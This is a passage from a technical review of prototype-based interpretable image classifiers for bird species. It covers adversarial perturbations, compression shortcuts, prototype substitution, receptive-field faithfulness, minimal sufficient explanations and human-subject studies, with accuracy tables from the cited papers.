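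For the first test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB with three backbones. They took photographs that the models classified correctly and picked a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. They then altered the photograph so that the same prototype would match somewhere else. They changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for people to see.

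In the published examples, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the real head had received. The scores were often above 4, which is very high for these models and about the same as the score for the sparrow's head in the introduction. The models still output the correct species, so a user would have seen a correct label with an absurd explanation.

This fails the first demand, because the network gave a high similarity score to a head and a stomach that no person would call alike. The explanation was faithful in the sense that the stomach's score did count toward the total, but it was no use to a person.

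The main evidence is a set of examples, but Hoffmann and colleagues also counted how often such changes work. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move the match of each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They used a lenient criterion: a photograph counted as a success if at least one of the five ended up with a higher score at the new place than at the old one, even if the other four matches stayed where they were. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one backbone and 93.0% with another.

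Researchers have long known that tiny, carefully chosen changes can make a neural network output the wrong label, and Hoffmann and colleagues say this result is not very surprising. When they chose changes of the same size to alter the label instead, the accuracy of both models fell to zero. ProtoPNet's explanations are therefore about as fragile as the labels of ordinary networks. Such changes don't arise by accident, so the test is little guide to how often a user would see a bad match in practice. It does show that nothing in the design ensures that a high score reflects a visible likeness.

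The standard defence is robust training, in which the program alters the training photographs in this way and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. It was not obvious that this would help, since it protects the label and not the location of a match. It did help, but accuracy fell sharply:

| Backbone | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
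| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Robust | 58.8% | 27.0% |

A loss of about 20 percentage points means one more mistake in every five photographs, and the matches still moved in about a third of cases. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fast version of robust training, and slower versions might reduce accuracy less. But few people would accept a loss near this size when the main alternative is an ordinary network with over 80% accuracy.

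### Birds with and without compression

In the second test, which involves no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and left the rest unchanged. They used JPEG, the most common format for photographs, at a quality setting of 20%. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. A similar difference in compression could easily arise by accident, for instance if a hospital collected its images of sick patients from one clinic and those of healthy patients from another.

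They then took a compressed test photograph that the model classified correctly, noted its best-matching prototype, and gave the model the uncompressed version. In the examples they show, the score for that prototype dropped considerably, although the two versions look nearly the same. The scores did not all fall by the same proportion, and many of the prototypes that ranked highest for the compressed version no longer did for the uncompressed one, so the model's explanation for its answer would have been different.

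This breaks the second demand, since a person finds the two versions alike and the network does not. Hoffmann and colleagues judged the likeness themselves; the section "What people can do with prototype explanations" covers studies that asked people to rate similarity. A careful viewer might notice some blockiness at such a low quality setting, but nobody would think it had anything to do with the species.

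The printed examples again come from three backbones, one model each, but the accuracy figures cover the whole test set. The middle two columns are for the models in the experiment. The last column is for models trained with a remedy, in which the program compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, regardless of species.

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Test photographs uncompressed | Uncompressed, after random compression in training |
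|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

On compressed photographs, the models did better than the ordinary ProtoPNets from the first test, probably because the compression narrowed the choice to half of the species. Without compression, the models lost this clue and were also misled. If accuracy on the untouched species stayed at about 80%, the models must have classified only 10% to 20% of the photographs of the other species correctly.

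The compression was a shortcut that any network might have learned. But ProtoPNet's designers promised that their model would let people see what it relies on, and here it did not. A user would have seen two birds' heads side by side with a high score, and nothing to suggest that the score depended on how the image was compressed. With the skin lesions in the previous section, the shortcut was a coloured disc that anyone could recognise in a prototype. Compression also leaves traces in the prototype's picture, but people don't notice them.

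Random compression removed most of the problem with little or no loss of accuracy, though Hoffmann and colleagues say the scores still varied somewhat between the two versions of a picture. However, someone has to suspect compression before they can apply this fix. The researchers expect that other kinds of noise, such as those in ultrasound and magnetic resonance images, could have the same effect, but they did not test this. They do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and describe their paper as a call for caution, especially in medicine, where a strange match is harder to spot than in a picture of a bird.

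### Naming birds by their likeness to cars

Unlike those two tests, which altered the photographs, Baniecki and Biecek's test altered the prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a later model that Ma, Donnelly and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024). Two of its designers, Chen and Rudin, also worked on ProtoPNet.

ProtoViT's backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and computes an embedding for each, using information from all the others. A prototype consists of up to four pieces, which can match four neighbouring squares in any arrangement, so a wing prototype can follow a wing that is folded or spread. The program uses the angle between each piece and its square's embedding to compute a similarity of at most 1, then adds the similarities, so a perfect match scores 4. With ten prototypes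 for each species, as in ProtoPNet, the model reached 85.8% accuracy on CUB with its best backbone, compared with 84.0% for the same backbone without prototypes.

Ma and colleagues also used an existing benchmark to test the model on photographs with small adversarial changes. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet, and its similarity scores changed by about 3%, compared with 24%. The location of its matches changed by 22%, almost as much as ProtoPNet's 24%. Newer designs can evidently make the scores steadier, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a match may still not correspond to the place where the model displays it.

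They also argue that projecting prototypes onto real training patches makes such a model inherently interpretable, and they criticise rival models that skip this step. Without projection, they argue, a prototype is an arbitrary list of numbers, and showing nearby patches cannot explain it because even the nearest may be far away. If this is right, the model's interpretability depends heavily on the picture that projection attaches to each prototype.

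Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViTs on birds and then replaced every prototype with the embedding of a patch from a photograph of a car. The models still had to name bird species. In another version, the replacements came from photographs of 13 bird species that do not occur in CUB. These are the average accuracies on CUB over five runs:

| Backbone | Prototypes from CUB birds | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
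|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the first backbone, a classifier that compared birds with cars was only about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one that compared them with birds. The classifier that used cars was about as accurate as the model Ma and colleagues published. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A cruder way of substituting the cars lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average, so the result depends on choosing suitable patches and adjusting the final weights to them.

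The model can recognise an auklet by its similarity to a headlight because a prototype enters the calculation only as a list of numbers, and the picture beside it has no influence on the score. The 2,000 prototypes may serve as fixed points from which the model locates a patch in the latent space, much as a walker can work out where she is on a map from her distances to three lampposts. As long as the points are well spread out, the final weights can turn the resulting scores into a species, whatever the prototypes depict. Baniecki and Biecek leave a full theoretical explanation to future work.

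The experiment shows that a model's accuracy is not evidence that its prototypes mean anything to a person. It also weakens the evidence designers usually give, which is a page of patches that match each prototype. Ma and colleagues print such pages and conclude that ProtoViT's prototypes have consistent meanings. Baniecki and Biecek could print a similar page for the car version. One prototype matched black wings with black car doors, another matched orange feathers with orange paint, and a third matched a bird's eye with a headlight, at a score of 3.23 out of 4. A viewer determined to find a likeness will often find one, and Baniecki and Biecek warn that their own reading of these pairs has the same bias.

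These experiments don't measure how misleading the pictures are in a model that nobody has tampered with. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the models and set out to make the pictures uninformative. In a normally trained ProtoViT, each prototype comes from a photograph of the right species, and training has pulled other patches of that species towards it, so its picture may be a fair guide to what it matches. A user would also notice the cars immediately, though perhaps not the unfamiliar birds, which on average lowered accuracy slightly less than the cars did.

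Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This goes further than their experiment, which shows only that a model's pictures could be meaningless. The experiment does support their narrower conclusion that the design alone cannot make a network interpretable and that people have to examine each trained model. They also showed, with PIP-Nets for medical images, that someone who controls the training can make a model give wrong labels on chosen inputs while its explanations look normal.

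Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models as a safer alternative. These models first predict features that people have named, such as "red throat", and then predict the species from those features. A named feature can't be replaced with an image of a car, but someone has to supply the names. They also note that nobody had yet tested hidden triggers against these models.

### Several pictures for each prototype

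Chen and Rudin, two of ProtoPNet's designers, wrote *This Looks Like Those* with two colleagues to address the ambiguity of single patches. The paper presents ProtoConcepts, a modification for ProtoPNet and similar models that makes each prototype a ball in the latent space instead of a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same score, and outside it the score falls with distance from the centre, as before. The program shows the user several training patches from inside the ball.

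ProtoConcepts gives all the patches in a ball the same score, so it treats them as interchangeable, and a user can look for what they have in common. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed a single patch with a red throat. The patches from ProtoConcepts included both red and grey throats below a grey head, so the red may not have been what mattered.

Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 80.1% to 80.7% with one backbone and falling from 78.0% to 77.9% with another. The designers also ran a study in which people recruited online saw explanations for the two most probable species, without the probabilities, and had to say which one the model had chosen. They were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's explanations, which is no better than guessing, and 62.1% of the time with those from ProtoConcepts. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

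The radius matters because a large ball can include patches with little in common. When the designers applied the method to ProtoPool and increased the starting radius from 4.5 to 5.0, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 85.0%, and the number of prototypes with at least one patch to show rose from 188 to 202. So here, too, accuracy is of little help in determining which pictures are right.

The designers acknowledge that the meaning of a set of pictures still depends on how the viewer sees them. More pictures help when people notice the shared feature. If all the training photographs of a species were compressed, every patch in the ball might contain compression artifacts, but a viewer would see five heads and conclude that the prototype stands for heads.

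### Naming the feature behind a match

Another reply is to state in words what drives the similarity score. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little unless we say in what respect (see "Whether explanation by neighbours is transparency"). In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) measured how much the score depends on each of hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture.

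Nauta and colleagues' program alters one feature of a photograph at a time, for instance by shifting its hues or warping its shapes, and records how far the similarity score falls. Suppose a patch's similarity to a prototype is 4.0, and falls to 2.5 when the hues change and to 3.6 when the shapes do. Hue then has an importance of 1.5 for this match, and shape 0.4. To make these numbers comparable, they tuned the five alterations so that each moved the embeddings by the same distance on average.

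To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these numbers over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype well. If a second photograph scored 0.5 and changing its hues made no difference, the plain average for hue would be 0.75. The weighted average would be (4.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 4.5, or 1.33. Without the weights, the many photographs that don't contain the part would make every feature look unimportant.

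Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on CUB. Many results matched what a person would expect, such as the importance of hue for a bright yellow patch, but others did not. Hue mattered most for a prototype that showed red webbed feet, although most people would probably assume that it stood for webbed feet. It also matched the red feet of birds without webbing. Another prototype showed a head with a red eye, but hue mattered little, and it also matched a black-eyed bird with similar light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much the same, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, one on texture and two on hue.

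These cases come from a normally trained model that nobody had attacked, so they are more relevant to everyday use than the stomach or car cases. They are also selected examples, and Nauta and colleagues do not say what share of the 2,000 prototypes would mislead people.

The importances are hard to verify because there is no independent record of what the network responds to. Nauta and colleagues checked that they were similar on training and test photographs. They report very small p-values as a sign that the two sets do not differ, but a small p-value in the test they name would normally indicate a difference. The photographs of red feet and striped faces are more convincing. Nauta and colleagues also warn that the features overlap, since smoothing away texture can slightly change a shape.

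*This Looks Like Those* and the designers of LucidPPN, a model described below, both object that knowing that hue matters does not tell a user which hue. The method also tests only five features, chosen in advance. Compression is not among them, though it would be easy to add. Finally, the method is a post-hoc explanation. If users need it to understand the prototypes, the model's own computation was not a sufficient explanation.

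### Separate scores for colour and for shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) splits the network into two branches so that users can see how well colour matches separately from shape and texture. The first branch receives the photograph in greyscale, so it has to rely on shape and texture. The second receives a tiny colour version and processes each pixel on its own, so it cannot detect shapes. For each prototype and each place in the picture, the model multiplies the two branches' scores. If a head matches at 0.9 in shape and texture but only 0.2 in colour, the combined match is 0.18, and the user can see that the colour didn't match.

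The prototypes also follow a fixed order of body parts, so the first might be the head for every species and the second the belly. Pach and colleagues arrange this with another network that finds the parts without human annotations. A user can then compare two species part by part.

LucidPPN was less accurate than PIP-Net on CUB (81.5% against 84.3%), but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%) and flowers (95.0% against 91.8%). Adding colour to the grey branch helped less than one might expect, raising accuracy on CUB from 80.4% to only 81.8%. On cars, colour made no difference, as one would hope, since most models of car come in many colours.

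Pach and colleagues also shifted the hues of the test birds while keeping their brightness the same. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Original photographs | Shifted hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Grey branch of LucidPPN alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

PIP-Net's drop in accuracy is surprising because its training rewards it for treating differently coloured copies of a photograph alike, though the colour shifts in this test were probably larger than those in training. The test shows how heavily PIP-Net relies on colour, which a user could not have learned from the patches it displays. The drop is not a fault in itself, since a person might also fail to recognise a green cardinal.

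In one study, 60 online workers each answered ten questions about which of two species a model had chosen. The 30 who saw explanations from LucidPPN were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the 30 who saw explanations from PIP-Net. The difference only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.044). The explanations also differed in layout, and LucidPPN's included a drawing of a bird with the parts marked, so the separation of colour may not account for all of the gain.

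Colour is the easiest feature to separate, because a program can remove it by converting the picture to grey. Pach and colleagues have no such method for separating shape from texture, and they list this as the model's main limitation. Compression artefacts remain after the conversion to grey, so the branch for shape and texture could still learn them, and the user would then see its score as a similarity in head shape.

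## Whether the patches shown account for the decision

An explanation that pairs two birds' heads could mislead a user even if the heads look alike to her and the network matched them for the same reason she would give. The similarity score might depend on pixels outside the patch she sees, and the few patches shown might not be enough to determine the species.

### How much of the photograph one cell depends on

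ProtoPNet draws its pictures by enlarging the seven-by-seven grid of scores to the size of the photograph, as if each cell stood for the 32-by-32-pixel square in the same position. But a cell's embedding usually also depends on pixels outside that square. The cell's receptive field is the set of all pixels that can affect its embedding.

A single row of 224 pixels is enough to show how receptive fields grow. Suppose the first layer of a small network computes each of its numbers from three neighbouring pixels and moves along two pixels at a time, which gives 112 numbers. The second layer treats those 112 numbers in the same way. Each of its results depends on three numbers from the first layer, which together cover seven pixels. Three more layers bring the row down to seven cells:

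| Layer | Cells in the row | Pixels from one cell to the next | Receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 7 | 32 | 63 |

In a photograph, a cell of the fifth layer would depend on up to 63 by 63 pixels, almost four times the area of its own square. Real backbones usually have many more layers. Three more layers that each combine three neighbouring cells, without reducing the number of cells, would each widen the receptive field by 64 pixels. It would then be 255 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph.

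Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, report that for most backbones in ProtoPNet and its successors, the average receptive field covers 100% of the photograph. The smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70%. Yet ProtoPNet's picture shows only the area around the top 5% of the enlarged scores. Carmichael and colleagues also object that enlarging the scores smoothly makes a coarse grid look like a measurement of every pixel.

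A cell's position in the grid also does not reliably show which part of the image activated it. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a two-layer network and an image of three by three pixels. In both layers, each position takes the value of its upper-left neighbour, and the second layer computes only every other position. If only the top-left pixel is lit, the output is a two by two grid in which only the bottom-right cell is active. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image would highlight the bottom-right corner, which had no influence on the output. Training is unlikely to produce a network this extreme, but ProtoPNet's design does not rule out such a shift.

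### Blacking out the important pixels

A receptive field includes every pixel that can affect a score, even if only slightly. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, measured how much the pixels in the patches shown affect the score. They ranked a photograph's pixels by their supposed importance to one similarity score, blacked out the top 2% in small steps, and averaged the share of the score that remained. A result of 1 means the pixels had no influence, and 0 means the whole score depended on them.

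They ranked the pixels by the models' own enlarged grids, by two general methods that trace a score back through the network (SmoothGrads and prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP), and at random. These are the results for CUB test photographs with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Model | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

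ProtoPNet's own pictures were much better than chance but somewhat worse than PRP's, while ProtoTree's were barely better than chance. The test was easier for ProtoPNet because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped its photographs to the bird, so even a misplaced patch would tend to land on the bird.

They also counted the patches that lay almost entirely on the background, with less than 5% of their area on the bird. In ProtoTree's own pictures, these made up 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching test patches. When PRP was used to locate the patches, they made up only 0.5% of each. Some of the ProtoTree nodes that showed sky or a green leaf may therefore have been responding to the bird.

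The share of background prototypes is uncertain. SmoothGrads put 14.5% of the test patches on the background, far more than PRP did. A patch also counts as being on the bird even if only a twentieth of it overlaps the bird, so the background may still contribute to many of the scores.

The same experiments suggest that scores depend on much less than the full receptive field. When Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out pixels in the prototypes' source photographs, in the order given by PRP, the average ProtoPNet score with a ResNet-50 backbone fell by 80% before 2% of the pixels were blacked out. Two percent is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell's square. With VGG-19, or in ProtoTree, the same drop took about 7% of the pixels. These figures probably make the scores look more local than they are, because a prototype matches its own source photograph perfectly, and ProtoPNet's score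 falls so steeply from a perfect match that almost any disturbance would remove most of it.

### Changing only the background

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the part of the photograph outside the displayed patch. For each CUB test photograph, their program finds the prototype with the highest score and draws a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity values. It then searches for changes outside the box that lower the score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not affect it. Hoffmann and colleagues' altered photographs could differ anywhere, so that test could not isolate the influence of the surroundings.

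The benchmark has three main measures. The location change compares the boxes before and after the alteration, and equals 1 minus the area they share as a fraction of the total area they cover. If a box of 60 by 60 pixels moves 30 pixels to the side, the two boxes share 1,800 of the 5,400 pixels they cover, so the location change is 0.67. The activation change is the fraction of the score that disappears, which was 75% in one example from Sacha and colleagues. The rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one.

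Among four models, ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable on every measure except location, and TesNet was the least. TesNet projects a patch onto each prototype instead of measuring its distance from the prototype. The projection probably explains why TesNet did well, since removing its special training terms made little difference. Both models were less vulnerable with a VGG-16 backbone, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to its smaller receptive field.

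The proposed remedy adds an alignment loss to training. The program runs each photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything blanked out except the region that one prototype matches. The loss is the difference between the two activation maps. The program also covers random rectangles in half of the training photographs. Together, these steps made all four models steadier, ProtoPNet the most and ProtoPool the least. The alignment loss lengthened training by about 40%.

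The benchmark searches for the most harmful change, so it shows that the surroundings can affect a score but not how much they usually do. A bird on a different branch might get nearly the same score.

### Stopping the backbone early

Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive field in their model, PixPNet, by using only the first part of an ordinary backbone, so each cell depends on fewer pixels. Its pictures show the exact receptive field of the matching cell instead of a crop from an enlarged grid. The model's last step has no weights to learn, because the total for a species is the sum of its own ten scores.

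To test the pictures, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored a photograph's pixels in order of importance until the similarity score returned to its original value. The fewer pixels this takes, the better the picture identifies what the score depends on. They did this for the exact receptive fields and for the enlarged grids of the same models, using uncropped CUB photographs:

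| Backbone | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Pixels restored, exact fields | Pixels restored, enlarged grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, up to the fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, up to the fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG-16, up to the fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, up to the fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

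In the first row, a cell depends on about a tenth of the photograph on average, but restoring pixels in the order ranked by the enlarged grid required 84.1% of them. The grid must have ranked some of the important pixels very low.

The results for PRP were less consistent. It did slightly worse than the enlarged grid on a shortened ResNet-50, although it had done better in Xu-Darme and colleagues' experiments. Which picture seems more faithful therefore depends partly on the test, for instance on whether it removes pixels from a photograph or adds them to noise.

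Limiting the receptive field reduces accuracy somewhat. The VGG-13 version is about as accurate as the best single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues tested on uncropped photographs (75.7%), but about five percentage points less accurate than PixPNets with larger fields. It also compares embeddings by angle, which may have improved its accuracy. The most accurate PixPNet reaches 81.8%, but its average receptive field covers the whole photograph, so Carmichael and colleagues' objection to other models applies to it too.

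ProtoPNet's published code lets accuracy on the test photographs influence training, and the published code of its successors also lacks a separate validation set. The reported accuracies of these models may therefore be somewhat inflated.

### Dividing a distance among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues keep most of ProtoPNet's design but draw the pictures differently. They also drop the logarithm from the similarity score, so each total is a weighted sum of the distances. They start from three rules that researchers have proposed for any method that assigns each pixel a share of an output. The shares should add up to the change in the output (completeness), a pixel with no influence should get zero (dummy), and a pixel that affects the output should not get zero (sensitivity). ProtoPNet's pictures break all three. The enlarged values don't add up to the distance, the shifted corner shows that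 pixels without influence can get a high value, and cropping discards pixels that had some influence.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy these rules. A pixel's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that pixel is added to a blank image, averaged over every possible order of adding the pixels. Suppose an image has only two regions, a bird and a branch. The output is 0 with neither, 3 with the bird alone, 1 with the branch alone and 5 with both. The bird adds 3 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3.5. The branch adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to 5, the output with both regions.

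Trying every order of a photograph's pixels would take too long, so the ProtoPFaith method uses a fast approximation. The experiments used photographs of birds and dogs, as well as chest X-rays, with five backbones. In every experiment, ProtoPFaith's pictures scored over a thousand times better than ProtoPNet's on a measure of how much the output changes when the highest-ranked pixels are altered.

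The ratio of a thousand is hard to interpret. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' test, ProtoPNet's pictures were only moderately worse than the best alternative, so it may just mean that the pictures scored close to zero on this measure. Shapley values also depend on what counts as a blank image, so a black background and a grey one could give different results.

ProtoPFaith, like PRP and SmoothGrads, is a saliency method applied after training. Advocates of prototype models had recommended these models as an alternative to such methods, but finding out which pixels a prototype matched apparently requires a saliency method. PixPNet avoids this need only to the extent that its receptive fields are small.

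### Whether the strongest matches settle the label

Even if every patch is in the right place, a user normally sees only the strongest matches, while the totals include many other scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, work out how many matches she would have to see before no other label was possible. A scoring sheet with two species and three prototypes is enough to show the idea:

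| Prototype | Score | Weight for clay-colored sparrow | Weight for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored head | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Brewer's wing | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Brewer's head | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 5 and 3, so the model outputs "clay-colored sparrow". An explanation that shows only the strongest match gives the head's score of 5 and implies that no other prototype scored higher. A photograph with scores of 5, 4 and 4 would fit the same explanation, but its totals would be 5 and 8, so the model would output "Brewer's sparrow".

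If the explanation adds the wing's score of 2, the remaining prototype can score at most 2, which limits the Brewer's total to 4. Every photograph that fits these two facts gets the label "clay-colored sparrow", so the user doesn't need the third score. Soria and colleagues use the term "abductive latent explanation" for a set of facts about the embeddings that guarantees the label for every input that satisfies them, and they look for sets without unnecessary facts.

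The first method lists the prototypes from the strongest down and stops once no possible combination of the remaining scores could change the label. A second method also uses the distances between prototypes, which stay fixed after training. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 from another, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the other. With ε at 0.0001, the patch's score against the other prototype is then at most 0.80.

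One fact can limit many other scores this way, but only for one of the 49 cells. Each fact in the second method therefore covers one cell and one prototype, and a bird model with 2,000 prototypes has 98,000 such pairs. The program adds pairs until they guarantee the label, then removes any that the guarantee doesn't need.

### How many scores real models need

For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, the first method needed 239 prototypes on average, 217 when the label was correct and 352 when it was wrong. On other datasets, it needed an average of 288 for flowers, 78 for cats and dogs, 25 for cars and 9 for handwritten digits. The second method needed 671 pairs on average for correct labels on CUB and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

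ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes for each species, and Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all ten-prototype explanations are misleading for the models they trained. The averages alone don't establish this. Correctly labelled cars needed an average of 12.3 prototypes, so ten may well have been enough for many of them. The average for birds is much further above ten, so the conclusion probably holds for most bird photographs.

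The lists are so long because they have to rule out 199 rival species. Suppose the scores for the ten prototypes of the bird's own species add up to 20, and the weights between prototypes and other species are all zero. As long as the lowest score on the list is 2 or more, a rival whose ten prototypes are not on the list could still reach 20. The program therefore has to keep adding prototypes at least until the scores fall below 2, which may take hundreds.

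This guarantee is stricter than most users would want. It covers every combination of scores within the limits, including ones that no real photograph would produce, such as equal scores for all ten prototypes of another species. If a user only wants to know why the model chose the clay-colored sparrow over Brewer's sparrow, 20 scores would fully explain the choice in a model without weights between classes.

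Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to newer models, including one that represents each prototype as a Gaussian distribution around a point. On CUB, listing the strongest prototypes first gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes needed on average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 211 |
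| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its final weights, most of which are zero and none of which are negative. On other data, PIP-Net had a smaller advantage or none when the strongest prototypes were listed first. For flowers it needed 135 prototypes, compared with 199 for ProtoPNet, but for cats and dogs it needed 131, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet and 63 for the Gaussian model. A method designed for PIP-Net's weights reduced its lists to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for cats and dogs. For three of the models in the table, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which suggests that a minority of photographs need very long lists.

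The roughly four prototypes that count towards PIP-Net's answer for a CUB photograph add up to the exact total for the species it predicts, but they don't show that the parts typical of other species are missing. The user can get that from the remaining facts in the list.

The length of the list also depends on how many prototypes a model has. ProtoPool's average of 67 is about 30% of its prototypes, whereas PIP-Net's average of 18 is about 2%. Soria and colleagues did not merge or remove redundant prototypes. Doing so would shorten the lists for any of these models.

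### Which parts of the explanation are faithful

The weighted sum in the last layer is faithful because the displayed scores and weights are the ones the model uses. Wolf and colleagues object that the logarithm in ProtoPNet's score breaks the linear relation between distances and totals. This is a problem only for someone who reads the distances, rather than the scores, as contributions to the total. A short list of scores is also accurate but incomplete, and it misleads only a user who assumes that these scores were enough to decide the species.

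The individual scores are faithful in the same narrow sense, since each is an exact function of the distance between two embeddings. Soria and colleagues also calculate their guarantees from such scores, so the guarantees would hold even if every picture showed the wrong part of the bird.

The location is less certain. The model records which of the 49 cells matched best, but the pixels responsible for the match are an estimate. The estimate is clearly better than chance for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs, but close to useless for ProtoTree.

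The classifier does not use the rectangular picture in its calculation, so the picture is a post-hoc explanation, even though the comparison it illustrates is not. Elhadri and colleagues add that a rectangle often contains several things. In one study of neighbourhoods with high and low house prices, the patches were so large that nobody could tell which feature had led to the decision.

Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that prototype models with ordinary convolutional backbones are not inherently self-explainable. That is too sweeping for the last layer but fair for the pictures, which most users will rely on to understand the model. Designers who want the displayed region to include everything that affected the score can restrict the receptive field. In the most restricted PixPNet, that region is about 70 by 70 pixels, still large enough to include a bird's head and some of the branch behind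 it.

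## What people can do with prototype explanations

A birdwatcher who sees the label "clay-colored sparrow" beside pictures of two matching bird heads may like the explanation and trust the label more because of it. She may also learn to predict the program's output, or notice when its label is wrong. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others, because an explanation she likes could lead her to accept a wrong label, and she could predict the output perfectly without knowing whether it is right.

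### Hiding the names of the birds

Kim and colleagues designed HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) to test different kinds of explanation on the same tasks. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and ran 19 studies with 50 people in each. Each study tested one method on one task. The four methods were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, GradCAM and BagNet. The last two produce heat maps, which colour the regions of an image by their importance. GradCAM makes its map after an ordinary network has classified the image, while BagNet is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and shows that evidence in its map.

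In the agreement task, participants see a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and rate how confident they are that the prediction is right. In the distinction task, they see four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and pick the right one. Someone who tends to agree with whatever a computer tells her will rate wrong predictions too highly in the agreement task, but this habit can't help her choose among the four predictions in the distinction task.

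Kim and colleagues hid the class names in both tasks, because anyone who knows what a cardinal looks like could otherwise answer from the name and ignore the explanation. They tested the prototype models only on CUB, whose species most people cannot tell apart anyway. But without the names, a comparison group that saw no explanations would have had no basis for answering, so Kim and colleagues compared their results with random guessing, which gives 50% in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task.

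Participants also saw simplified explanations. For ProtoPNet, they saw the matches between prototypes and the photograph without most of the technical details. For ProtoTree's distinction task, they saw the model's path up to the last two tests and then made those two decisions themselves, which led them to one of four species.

### Belief in wrong predictions

These are the results of the agreement task on CUB, with the difference between the two columns added:

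| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

On average, participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just heard. That is plausible, but every prediction in these studies came with an explanation, so participants might have believed just as many wrong predictions without one.

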